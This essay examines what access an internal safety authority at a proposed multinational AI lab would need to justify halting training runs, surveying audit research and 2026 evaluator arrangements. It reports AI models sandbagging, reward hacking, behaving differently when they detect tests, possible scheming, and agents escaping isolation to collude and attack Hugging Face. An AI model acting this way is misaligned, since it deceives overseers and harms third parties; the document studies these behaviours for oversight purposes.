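# Access rights of an internal AI safety authority to models, training runs and staff

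## What the safety authority is and what it must be able to see

A joint lab is a laboratory that several states found, fund and govern together to train frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. None exists yet. Researchers have published designs for one since at least 2023, often arguing that a single well-guarded project would face less pressure to race and would be freer to stop if its models became dangerous. The lab would need a safety authority, an internal body that assesses danger and can order a training run to stop (a "halt"). An authority that sees only what the lab chooses to show it can still issue halts, but it will struggle to defend them. Much of the design problem is therefore deciding its access rights, which are legal entitlements to see, test, copy or question something without the permission of those it oversees.

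Governments have begun to ask for this general kind of access, but so far without much detail. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), 22 political leaders issued a statement on 21 September 2026 calling for independent evaluators to have enough access to assess the risks of advanced models. They also called for UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards and enable verification. The statement is not binding and sets no threshold for intervention. The listed signatories do not include the United States or China, where most of the leading labs are based.

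### Proposals for a joint lab

Many of the designs are called a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) sorts them into five concepts and notes that opinions have differed on the form, function and purpose of such a body. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) separates a CERN that trains frontier models from one that builds applications for the public good and one that studies safety. A halt matters most in the frontier version, where the project could pause to address a participating government's significant concerns about the next phase. A government is unlikely to have well-founded concerns unless someone has shown it what the previous phase produced.

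The most demanding frontier lab to oversee is the one proposed in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023). MAGIC would be the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most of the work people do.) The paper calls for constant oversight, with the means to abort a training run that shows dangerous capabilities, because a model can gain abilities quickly during training and an audit of the finished product would come too late. It does not specify who would oversee the runs or what they could access. Its security rules would make oversight harder. Scientists would work in compartments and sign strict non-disclosure agreements, with prison among the penalties. On a plain reading, an engineer who noticed something alarming would need an exemption before telling an overseer.

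*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, comes closer to proposing an internal safety authority. Its European lab has a board of political representatives at the top and two independent expert boards that report to it. The Mission Alignment Board, which is protected from management influence, carries out targeted internal audits and publishes parts of them. The Scaling and Deployment Board audits how well the lab follows its own safety and security framework. The governance chapter also calls for whistleblower protection and disclosure about models still in training, and it treats hiding information without a clear security reason as possible grounds for ending a research program. The expert boards can advise and audit, but neither has the power to halt work, and no clause says which records the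 auditors may demand. Decisions rest with the member states, which would get quarterly reports from the lab's leadership, so a training run could start and finish between reports.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project modeled on Intelsat, the satellite organization that the United States and its partners set up. The text is a work in progress, and its author expects many of the specifics to be wrong. Nine founding members (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would hire one or more companies to develop AGI. The United States would hold 52% of the votes and the other eight founders 15% between them. The fuller version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, includes a draft treaty with a list of "major decisions" that need a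 two-thirds vote, among them choosing the contractor, deploying a model and releasing its weights. Stopping a training run is not on the list, so it would seem to need only a simple majority, which the United States holds by itself.

The draft gives the other reading only limited support. It requires development to follow a responsible scaling policy (rules that tie further training to safety measures), and it counts "enforcement" of the project's agreements as a major decision. But the United States, with 52% of the votes, can block a two-thirds majority too, and the plan names no internal safety body that could act without a vote.

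Forethought's plan provides kill switches at the data centers, which the leadership of every founding member could use. Forethought wants them as a guard against an American takeover of the project, but concedes that Washington might not accept them. The fallback is for each founder to own a share of the chips and be able to destroy it. Kill switches are a weak safety tool because they can be used without evidence. A government that cannot read the training run's records must either cut the power without knowing whether the run is dangerous or do nothing. Each founder would also hold one part of the model's encrypted weights, and two-thirds of the founders, six governments out of nine, would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. A safety authority added to this plan would need the consent of six governments to open a stored model, unless the treaty gave it a key it could use at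 any time.

*A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025) uses Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, the high-containment facilities where scientists handle the deadliest pathogens, as a precedent for operating protocols and decision-making. It also covers leaks and the response to global security threats. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes an earlier proposal by Cass-Beggs and others, under which the joint lab would develop models above a "tolerable" level of risk, and nobody could develop models above an "unacceptable" level until adequate controls existed. The biological comparison probably fits containment better than detection, because staff in a Level 4 laboratory usually know which virus they are storing. Staff in an AI lab have to test a model to find out what it can do, and during a training run the model keeps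 changing between tests.

### What a training run consists of

A model is physically a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training sets these numbers, using a compute cluster of thousands of specialized chips wired together in one or more data centers. It normally has two main stages.

In pre-training, software feeds the model a huge body of text and other data. At each step the model predicts what comes next, and the software measures the error and shifts every weight slightly to reduce it. After an enormous number of steps, the model has learned much of what the data contain, including material nobody meant to teach it. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as fixing a program or finding a fact, a grader scores each attempt, and the software shifts the weights toward whatever scored well. The tasks and graders matter as much here as the text does in pre-training,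 because a grader that rewards cheating will train the model to cheat. Petropoulos and colleagues observed in 2025 that progress had come to depend heavily on reinforcement learning.

The software periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. Engineers use checkpoints to restart after a crash, test the model midway or branch off a new version. The software also logs the error at each step, scores on tasks, chip failures, and who started which job with what settings. A run leaves behind the model itself, as a series of checkpoints, and outside-the-box evidence: training data, source code, run logs, documents and what staff remember.

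The cluster can be spread across several sites. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, in *Access is Not Safety*, propose a joint lab in which mid-sized states would pool computers across borders, since distributed training lets data centers in different countries work on the same run. They add that the newer techniques have not been demonstrated at the scale of the largest frontier models. If the techniques do work at that scale, the records of one run could be subject to the laws of several countries.

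### The claims behind a halt

A halt costs the lab money and delays its work, and the lab's management or some of its members will probably contest it. The safety authority must be able to defend the order on four points, each with different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Which run | Job records from the cluster, run settings, a list of checkpoints and their copies | Cluster operators, engineers |
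| What danger | Tests on a recent checkpoint, the weights, the training data, the reinforcement learning tasks | Research teams, data suppliers |
| How sure | Repeated tests, full test logs, a search of the training data for the test questions, staff accounts | Evaluation teams, individual staff |
| Why now | Results across successive checkpoints, the training plan, plans for using the model inside the lab | Management |

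Engineers can resume training from a checkpoint, a saved state of the run, on other chips and under another job name. An order to stop a run therefore has to cover its checkpoints and anything derived from them, as well as the named job. The authority can list those checkpoints and derivatives only if it can read the cluster's records itself.

The danger and the degree of certainty are harder, since the science of testing models is immature. Scholefield and colleagues report that changing the wording of a test can significantly alter a model's results, that nobody can foresee every harmful scenario, and that the UK's AI Security Institute does not believe its own evaluations can certify a system as safe. They also cite a researcher named Righetti, who argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, but that one that passes is not necessarily dangerous,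 because a model that can answer questions about biology may still be unable to help a novice build a weapon. Righetti would work backward from the evidence that would persuade policymakers to pause development, such as a randomized trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with a model's help. Such a trial would take a while, and the training run could finish before the authority had the results.

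Even the reassuring half of Righetti's argument assumes that the model is making an honest attempt, and the scores may not show whether it is. According to Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, the evaluation group METR reported in June 2026 that an OpenAI model cheated too much for METR to measure its capabilities reliably. An authority in that position needs the logs of what the model did during the test, and probably the tasks and graders used to train it. Separate experiments address how much an assessor can learn from each level of access to the model itself.

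"Why now" is the claim most likely to decide the dispute, because management can nearly always propose finishing the run and testing afterward. The authority has to answer with evidence of how the risk is changing. For example, a test score that doubled over the last few checkpoints and a plan to give the model internet access next week together make a case for stopping that neither makes alone. The score is in the test records, but the plan is in a planning document, which an authority with rights over models only would not see.

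The access the authority needs depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues contrast Righetti, who assumes that policymakers must show danger, with Miotti and Wasil, who want developers to supply affirmative evidence of safety. If the authority must prove danger, the lab can protect a run by withholding documents, whereas a lab that must prove safety has a reason to open its files, because missing documents count against it. Requiring proof of safety would let the authority manage with weaker access rights, but it would also stop some harmless runs that lacked the paperwork. It would not help against a run the lab never reported, because nobody would have asked for proof.

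### Who can refuse

The lab's management controls the passwords and the staff's time, and its reputation depends on finishing models. In the plan of Petropoulos and colleagues, the Executive Director appoints and dismisses the other directors, including the Director of Security. The Director of Security and the Scaling and Deployment Board share responsibility for making sure that the lab follows the safety framework. The Director of Security would therefore depend for his job on the Executive Director, whose project a halt would stop.

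Member states can also refuse access, even though they created the authority. Some will have supplied secret information, such as weapons intelligence for dangerous-capability tests, and states commonly share secrets under originator control, which lets the supplier decide who else may see them. Forethought picks the five English-speaking founders partly because they already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information. The other four founders are not part of those arrangements, so a German or Japanese inspector might not be allowed to read the file behind a test even though her Canadian colleague could.

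The host state, where the lab or its computers are located, also has the advantage of physical control. Forethought would put half of the computing capacity in the United States. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, goes further toward American leadership by giving control of frontier runs to a US-led public-private partnership of allies. The need for security strengthens the host's position. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND finding that it may be impossible to keep determined states from stealing model weights without government help, and a government that guards the building will expect a say over who enters it. The host can also use its export laws, as Europe learned in June 2026 when a US order cut every foreign national off from an Anthropic model. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral site in a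 country like Singapore, but the government there would then have the leverage.

Some rights holders belong to neither the lab nor its member governments. They include companies that license data or software to the lab, publishers whose text is in the training set, and contractors with their own methods. Chatham House, the London policy institute, expects commercial labs to want to keep proprietary data, model design and engineering insights private. It also reports a worry that proper testing may require copying a model, which could hurt its owner and spread the model before anyone has tested it adequately. Forethought's draft treaty gives the project ownership of the work done under it, but that clause does not clearly cover existing training code that a contractor brings to the project.

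### Where an access right can be written

Drafters can put an access right in the constituent treaty, in secondary rules or in a contract, and the choice determines whom the right binds. The constituent treaty founds the organization, and changing it requires the members' agreement. It binds the member states, including the host, so a right that must hold against a government belongs there. Detailed lists are harder to keep current in a treaty. A list of records that looked complete in 2023 might well have covered pre-training data but left out reinforcement learning tasks, and reopening a treaty to add them is slow. Forethought's draft is easier to change because it allows amendment by a two-thirds vote, but the nine founders together hold 67% of the vote and could remove an access right over the objections of all the other members.

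A treaty that establishes a lab also determines what happens if the lab refuses its safety authority access. CERN's convention makes it an intergovernmental organization with privileges and immunities, which Chatham House considers a protection from political pressure. Such immunity also generally prevents national courts from intervening. A safety authority inside such a lab could not count on a local judge to order access, so the treaty would have to give someone else that power.

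Secondary rules are those the organization's own organs make under the treaty, such as staff regulations and security procedures. They suit technical detail and bind management and staff directly, but the board that adopts them can also repeal them, possibly during a dispute. In *Building CERN for AI*, the lab's leadership writes the safety framework together with the Scaling and Deployment Board, so the people under audit help draft the standard. The same plan has a more promising idea, a governance plan that would add new checks once models crossed preset thresholds. An access right could then expand without a new vote each time. The lab's legal form also affects these arrangements. Petropoulos and colleagues favor a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU partnership body that Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union already allows, so their lab would have no founding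 treaty of its own.

Contracts can bind companies, which treaties between states do not bind directly. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes an international safety research project that would obtain models through agreements with leading developers. But a contract binds only its signatories, and it can lapse or come up for renegotiation just when relations have soured. Chatham House doubts that developers' voluntary promises of access will mean much without hard regulatory requirements behind them. A joint lab would be in a stronger position than an outside research project because it would be the customer. Its procurement rules could require every data license and contractor agreement to include a clause giving the safety authority access.

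## What auditors find at each level of access to a model

A clause that grants access to "the model" could mean anything from a chat window to a full copy of the weights. Two groups of researchers published lists of the options in January 2026, and a few experiments give some idea of what an auditor can find with each.

### The levels of access

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels of access to a model, each exposing more of the lab's secrets than the one below. With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs and reads outputs. The auditor gets more than a customer does, which can include checkpoints saved during training, a version without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and the raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers).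 Without this extra access, an auditor could mistake the effect of a safety filter for a lack of skill. But nobody can try more than a small fraction of the possible inputs, so the results depend on which ones the auditor thinks of. Black-box testing has also proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change how a model behaves.

Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals. Output probabilities show how likely the model was to write each word, which gives a steadier estimate of its abilities than counting right and wrong answers. Charnock and colleagues also include fine-tuning at this level, where auditors train the model a little further on their own examples to see whether it has hidden skills.

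White-box access gives an auditor full access to the model, including its activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) and gradients (which show how a small change inside the model would alter its output). The auditor can look for internal patterns that accompany lying, or change the model's internal state partway through an answer to see the effect. In openly published models, these methods have uncovered harmful behavior that input-output testing missed. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried them on a closed commercial model.

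Documents and time also matter, but Charnock and colleagues think neither makes up for shallow access to the model. A backdoor is very hard to find from outside the model, even with the entire training set. They want evaluators to have at least 20 working days, a figure from the EU's code of practice. The outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, sort audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust.

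| Assurance level | Access | What the audit can find | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited (weeks) | Black-box, a few documents about one system | Dangerous skills that standard tests bring out, glaring gaps in the paperwork | Skills that take expertise to draw out, any deliberate concealment |
| Moderate (months) | Grey-box, samples of training logs, computing records, staff interviews | Carelessness, cherry-picked results, practice that departs from policy | Problems outside the sample, long-running concealment |
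| High (years) | White-box, training data, authority to examine any decision | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Tampering with the monitoring itself |
| Very high (continuous) | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

A limited audit takes the company's statements largely at face value, and a moderate one assumes that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor. If the lab is contesting a halt ordered by the safety authority, the authority can't safely do either, so it probably needs the "high" level. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that level was very difficult to reach but might be ready by early 2027 if investment began soon. They very roughly estimated that each of the top two levels would cost several million dollars a year, which is small compared with the cost of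 a frontier training run.

The two taxonomies draw the line between black-box and grey-box access differently. Charnock and colleagues count raw output scores as grey-box access, but Brundage and colleagues include them in a limited audit that they call black-box. If a treaty granted "grey-box access" without listing what that includes, the lab's lawyers could dispute what it covers.

### Audit games

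Researchers test auditors with audit games, in which one team prepares a model with a hidden fault and another team tries to find it without being told what it is. Anthropic ran one in 2025 with a model whose hidden objective was reward hacking, which means getting high scores without doing the task as intended. Three of the four auditing teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that a team with the weights and the training data succeeded, while the team limited to an API (an interface for sending inputs and receiving outputs) did not.

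This result is weaker support for white-box access than it looks. Only one team had the shallow access, and it might have failed anyway. The other teams got both the weights and the training data, so the comparison can't show which mattered. The game also didn't include a problem-free model, so it gives no false-alarm rate.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the UK AI Security Institute. Sandbagging is underperforming on a test while being capable of more. The auditors received five models, two of which were sandbagging, and had to say which. In the first phase, they spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and running probes, which are small detectors that read a model's activations for signs of deception. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could also fine-tune the models. The percentages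 show how confident the auditors were that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on one hacking test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Innocent | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Innocent | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Innocent | 95% | 95% |

After phase one, the team was right about one of the five models. It had flagged all three innocent models and judged only Cedar, which was not innocent, fit to deploy. With fine-tuning it was right about two. It still flagged two of the three innocent models, and it now caught Cedar but missed Oak, which it had caught in phase one. Taylor and colleagues warn against inferring detection rates from a game with so few models and a single auditing team. I would still treat the false alarms as a warning, because the innocent models had nothing worse than odd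 habits such as switching languages or piling up double negatives.

Some of the team's mistakes were due to a lack of time. It never fine-tuned any model on the hacking test, which Taylor and colleagues later found would probably have exposed Oak. The team also didn't use all the access it had. Its probes pointed to Cedar and would have improved its guesses somewhat, but the team didn't trust them because they had also reacted to the double negatives.

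Fine-tuning was better at removing sandbagging than at diagnosing it. Training on a single worked example of a correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, but it sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging. This may be enough for a decision to halt, because the safety authority mainly needs to know what the model can do, and it can measure that after fine-tuning without settling whether the model was holding back before. Taylor and colleagues caution that the models they made to sandbag may be easier to restore than a model that came to underperform without anyone intending it.

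*AuditBench* is a larger successor, with 56 models and 14 hidden behaviors, such as constant flattery or a slight preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI agent investigate each model 16 times with each set of tools, and counted a run as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which was black-box. With that tool, a second AI wrote many varied openings, and the model under audit continued them as plain text, outside the usual chat format.

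White-box tools did worse. They raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but the agent did slightly better without them on the most resistant models. A tool meant to make the model more honest cut the overall success rate to 22.3%, partly because the model then admitted to faults it didn't have.

These results count against the idea that deeper access always finds more, though the investigator was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and often failed to use the tools it had. In two-thirds of the runs that offered a simpler version of the text-continuation tool, the investigator never tried it. A human team or a stronger agent might learn more from activations. *AuditBench* also includes no models without a hidden behavior, so it doesn't measure how often an agent with ten guesses would report one that isn't there. The more useful finding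 for drafters is probably that the best-performing black-box tools need an interface that accepts raw text, which a right to "chat with the model" would not guarantee.

### What depth adds for different questions

Goyal and colleagues separately varied how much of the model an auditor sees, how many queries she can make, and how large a detector she can train. The best combination depended on what the auditor wanted to find out. More queries helped her estimate whether a model treats two groups of people differently, but access to the model's internals added little because any difference already appears in the outputs.

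In another task, a dishonest developer sometimes returned the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. Auditors who saw only the final answer could do no better than guess, however many queries they made. Seeing more of the model's internals generally helped, and the layer nearest the input added information that later layers seemed to have lost. The experiment used small models built for the purpose, but a safety authority that sends its questions through an interface run by the lab's staff would be vulnerable to the same substitution. The simplest remedy is to let the authority run its own copy of each checkpoint on machines it controls.

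Goyal and colleagues found that access to one internal layer of a large language model made detectors better at spotting its lies, while further layers added almost nothing. They scored each detector by the chance that it rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest answer, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With 3,000 transcripts and no internals, detectors averaged 0.90. With one internal layer, they averaged 0.92 with 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. But when the researchers tested the detectors with the fullest access on kinds of lies absent from the detectors' training, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and the score for one kind of lie was close to guessing. Auditors can only train a detector on kinds of lies they already have examples of, and the lie that matters in a halt may well be of another kind.

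### Apollo Research's case for white-box access

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) bases its case for deeper access on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use and behave differently in the test. Apollo, which tests frontier models for deception, ran an experiment with OpenAI on the model o3. When the researchers deleted the passages in o3's reasoning that treated the situation as a test, the model's rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. A safety authority that measured the lower rate would substantially underestimate the danger.

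Auditors can catch some evaluation awareness by reading the chain of thought, but only when the model writes down its suspicion that it is being tested. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the model wrote down such suspicions at a rate of 0.8%, while tools that read its activations found signs of unwritten evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%. Apollo Research concludes that outside evaluators need access to activations by default wherever they can reasonably suspect evaluation awareness or sandbagging.

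The two experiments support different access rights. The o3 experiment required the ability to edit the model's reasoning, which goes beyond ordinary black-box access but doesn't involve activations. The Mythos result does depend on activations, and nobody can verify the 6.5% figure because there is no independent record of what the model was representing.

Apollo also proposes parity, under which outside evaluators would get whatever kind of access the company's own evaluators used, unless the company can show that it is unnecessary. A founding treaty with this rule would cover new methods without being amended. The treaty would also need to set a minimum, because a lab that did little testing of its own could otherwise give the authority very little access.

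### Assessing the training run

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that outsiders should examine how a model develops during training, as well as the model at a single moment. The worry is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. A finished model could escape detection if it misbehaved only when nobody could notice and its reasoning was too obscure to interpret. An earlier checkpoint might hide its scheming less well, so an auditor who examined it could see the problem before further training concealed it.

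The proposed assessments begin with tests on intermediate checkpoints. Outside assessors can send the lab a fixed set of tests to run or query the checkpoints directly, which is more useful because they can follow up on strange answers. Tests alone can't show whether the same behavior occurred in training, so Apollo Research also wants data inspections. These cover the reinforcement learning tasks, the graders and the records of the model's attempts, including the reward each received. If the model was scheming on those tasks and scoring well, training was reinforcing the scheming. The records would also help show whether the cause was one broken dataset or a pressure spread across hundreds of tasks. A safety authority might lift its halt within days in the first case but refuse to in the second.

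A process review looks at what the developers did when something went wrong. For example, engineers might notice alarming passages in the chain of thought and add training examples with more acceptable reasoning. Doing this once may be sensible, but if they do it every time, the model may just learn to write acceptable reasoning, and its chain of thought would no longer warn staff of problems. The authority could detect this pattern only from a log of what staff observed and how they responded.

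Apollo Research, which proposes assessing models during training, is "very uncertain" that scheming is easier to see then than afterward. Nobody has yet observed scheming emerge in the wild, so there is no tested method of looking for it. Nobody knows how many corrective interventions are too many, either. Apollo intends to carry out these assessments itself, so it would benefit if they became standard. Still, the case for them is stronger at a joint lab, because a run has to be halted while it is under way, and assessors can work during the run without delaying it.

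### Whether the tools can justify a halt

Management could reply that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, is too unreliable to justify stopping an expensive run, and a good deal of evidence supports this. One of the newer tools is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) of Anthropic introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One model turns an activation into a written description, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not require the description to be true. Given a text about a royal dynasty, the tool may name a king whom the text never mentions. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the number of false claims but found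 that training the tool for longer can make it worse at some auditing tasks.

The same tool has also produced findings that people could check without relying on it. Early checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the user's first language not being English. That led the researchers to the training data, where they found translated prompts paired with untranslated replies. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave the tool to AI agents investigating the model from Anthropic's 2025 game. These agents could find the root cause without the training data, which earlier agents had needed.

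The objection counts against a halt based on activation readings alone. It is a poor reason to refuse access, because the authority can use a reading to decide where to look, then justify the halt with evidence it finds in the data or in a repeated test. Deeper access also allows methods that don't depend on interpretability, such as fine-tuning, which was the most effective method in the UK game. Less intrusive methods can be unreliable too, since the UK team relied mainly on transcripts and prompts when it flagged every innocent model.

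### What an alarm or a pass proves

How much a test result should change the authority's judgment depends on three rates: the share of training runs that are dangerous, the share of dangerous runs the test flags, and the share of safe runs it flags by mistake. As an example with invented figures, suppose 5% of training runs are dangerous, so that 1,000 runs include 50 dangerous ones and 950 safe ones.

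| | Black-box test | White-box test |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous runs it flags (invented) | 40%, or 20 of 50 | 80%, or 40 of 50 |
| Safe runs it flags (invented) | 10%, or 95 of 950 | 2%, or 19 of 950 |
| Chance of danger after an alarm | 20 of 115, or 17% | 40 of 59, or 68% |
| Chance of danger after a pass | 30 of 885, or 3.4% | 10 of 941, or 1.1% |

This is Bayes' rule. With $p$ for the prior chance of danger, $d$ for the detection rate and $f$ for the false-alarm rate, the chance of danger after an alarm is

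$$\frac{pd}{pd+(1-p)f}$$

An authority that halted a run on every black-box alarm would be wrong about five times in six and would soon lose the lab's cooperation. With the white-box test, it would be wrong about one time in three, mostly because of the lower false-alarm rate. If the black-box test still caught only 40% of dangerous runs but flagged 2% of safe ones, a flagged run would have a 51% chance of being dangerous. If it instead caught 80% of dangerous runs but still flagged 10% of safe ones, that chance would be only 30%.

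Passing the black-box test is weak evidence of safety, since it lowers the chance of danger only from 5% to 3.4%. The detection rate matters most after a pass, because the remaining danger lies in the runs the test missed. Even after a white-box pass, the chance of danger is about 1.1%, which may be too high if the danger is a catastrophe.

The authority could run the less intrusive test first and use the white-box test only if the first raised an alarm. The chance of danger would then be 89% if the white-box test also raised an alarm and 4% if it did not. These figures assume that the two tests make independent mistakes. They may not, because in the UK game unusual behaviour in harmless models caused errors by both the people reading transcripts and the probes.

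Testing every checkpoint raises the chance of a false alarm. If errors are independent, a test with a 10% false-alarm rate has a 65% chance of going off at least once over ten checkpoints of a safe run, and a test with a 2% rate has an 18% chance. An authority that tests throughout a run therefore needs a rule for confirming an alarm before it orders a halt.

Real white-box tools may perform much worse than the invented ones. A detector that caught 80% of cases with 2% false alarms would score at least 0.78 on the scale that Goyal and colleagues use, and theirs averaged 0.67 on unfamiliar lies. The authority could measure its error rates by regularly giving its auditors a mix of models with planted faults and models known to be harmless, without telling them which were which. To do that, it would need the right to keep old checkpoints and enough computing power to run them.

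## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

At a working lab, the company decides what auditors can see, as the researchers who designed the audit games did there. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each had to settle terms for embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer on its systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised "ongoing, employee-like access" in a September essay quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). The evaluators were to check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, pledged on 12 September to do the same. The two companies then agreed to quite different terms, and neither gave its evaluators any power to stop a training run.

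### Employee-like access at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from the nonprofit METR had started work. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it shows the material to evaluators, who publish evidence and conclusions.

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic has given six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

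The evaluators still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture (the design of its neural network). Excluding customer data would seldom interfere with halting a training run, since a model in training usually has no customers yet. The exclusion for privileged information is harder to limit, because a company that has its lawyers run the inquiry into an incident can often bring much of the record under privilege, and reporting incidents is part of the evaluators' job.

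A change in a model's architecture can itself be dangerous. Some AI researchers want companies to avoid "neuralese", in which a model reasons in numbers instead of words and leaves no readable chain of thought. An evaluator who can't see the architecture might have to infer such a change from the model's behavior.

Anthropic gave up any veto over what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It kept the right to redact an assessor's report, but only for narrowly defined categories of material. METR can say publicly what kind of material is missing and whether it thinks the removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the material. If Anthropic cut a paragraph about a change in architecture, for example, METR could tell readers that the paragraph existed and that they can't judge the main finding without it. The same rule could be more useful in a joint lab,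 because representatives of the member governments could ask to read the missing paragraph.

Anthropic is developing three tiers for outside evaluators, and METR is so far the only one in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. The highest tier adds employee-like access, with similar publication rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freer publication after the review, which gives SecureBio some reason to please the company it is reviewing.

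Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, concludes from the lack of a veto that the company would not be able to silence its evaluators. That may be true of publication, but the terms don't seem to answer an objection Gyges raised a month before they came out, which is that Anthropic can revoke, at its own discretion, any authority METR has over it. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and too close to the company, and thinks it would probably have to recuse itself under the independence rules for financial auditors. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some lab staff.

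Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. The comparison fits a joint lab better than it fits METR, because a bank can't remove its supervisor, and a joint lab couldn't remove the safety authority if the lab's founding treaty had placed it there.

### The escorted exercise at OpenAI

OpenAI had let outside researchers onto its premises twice during the summer, before Altman made his pledge. The first exercise ran from 21 July to 11 August and tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves). METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, sent one researcher each. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They had escorts on site and worked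 on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

The researchers found several new vulnerabilities in the monitoring system. OpenAI later told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers have not verified the fixes. A safety authority that halted a run over a fault would need the right to return and test the repair before letting the run resume.

OpenAI received a 61-page report on the exercise, while the public received a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the exercise ended. OpenAI could redact the summary, and METR and Redwood could not disclose the redactions on their own. Under such terms, readers can't easily tell whether a finding was mild or had been heavily edited. METR and Redwood expect more openness in future evaluations.

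### What METR received in the Hugging Face investigation

The second visit followed an emergency in July. OpenAI was running its agents through ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, when many of them broke out of their isolation and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI brought in two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher on contract to METR. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages on an unauthorized board and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

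METR had set out in July what a full investigation of such an incident should cover. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that investigators would first establish which models took part, under what conditions and with what safeguards. They would then look for the root cause, such as a reinforcement learning run that had rewarded this kind of behavior, and assess whether the developer's planned fixes would remove it. METR thought this could take weeks or months.

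OpenAI initially offered two days. It also set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. Earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own inquiry and its planned remedies were outside the scope. The investigators could therefore reconstruct what the agents did but had little opportunity to find out what in the agents' training had led them to do it.

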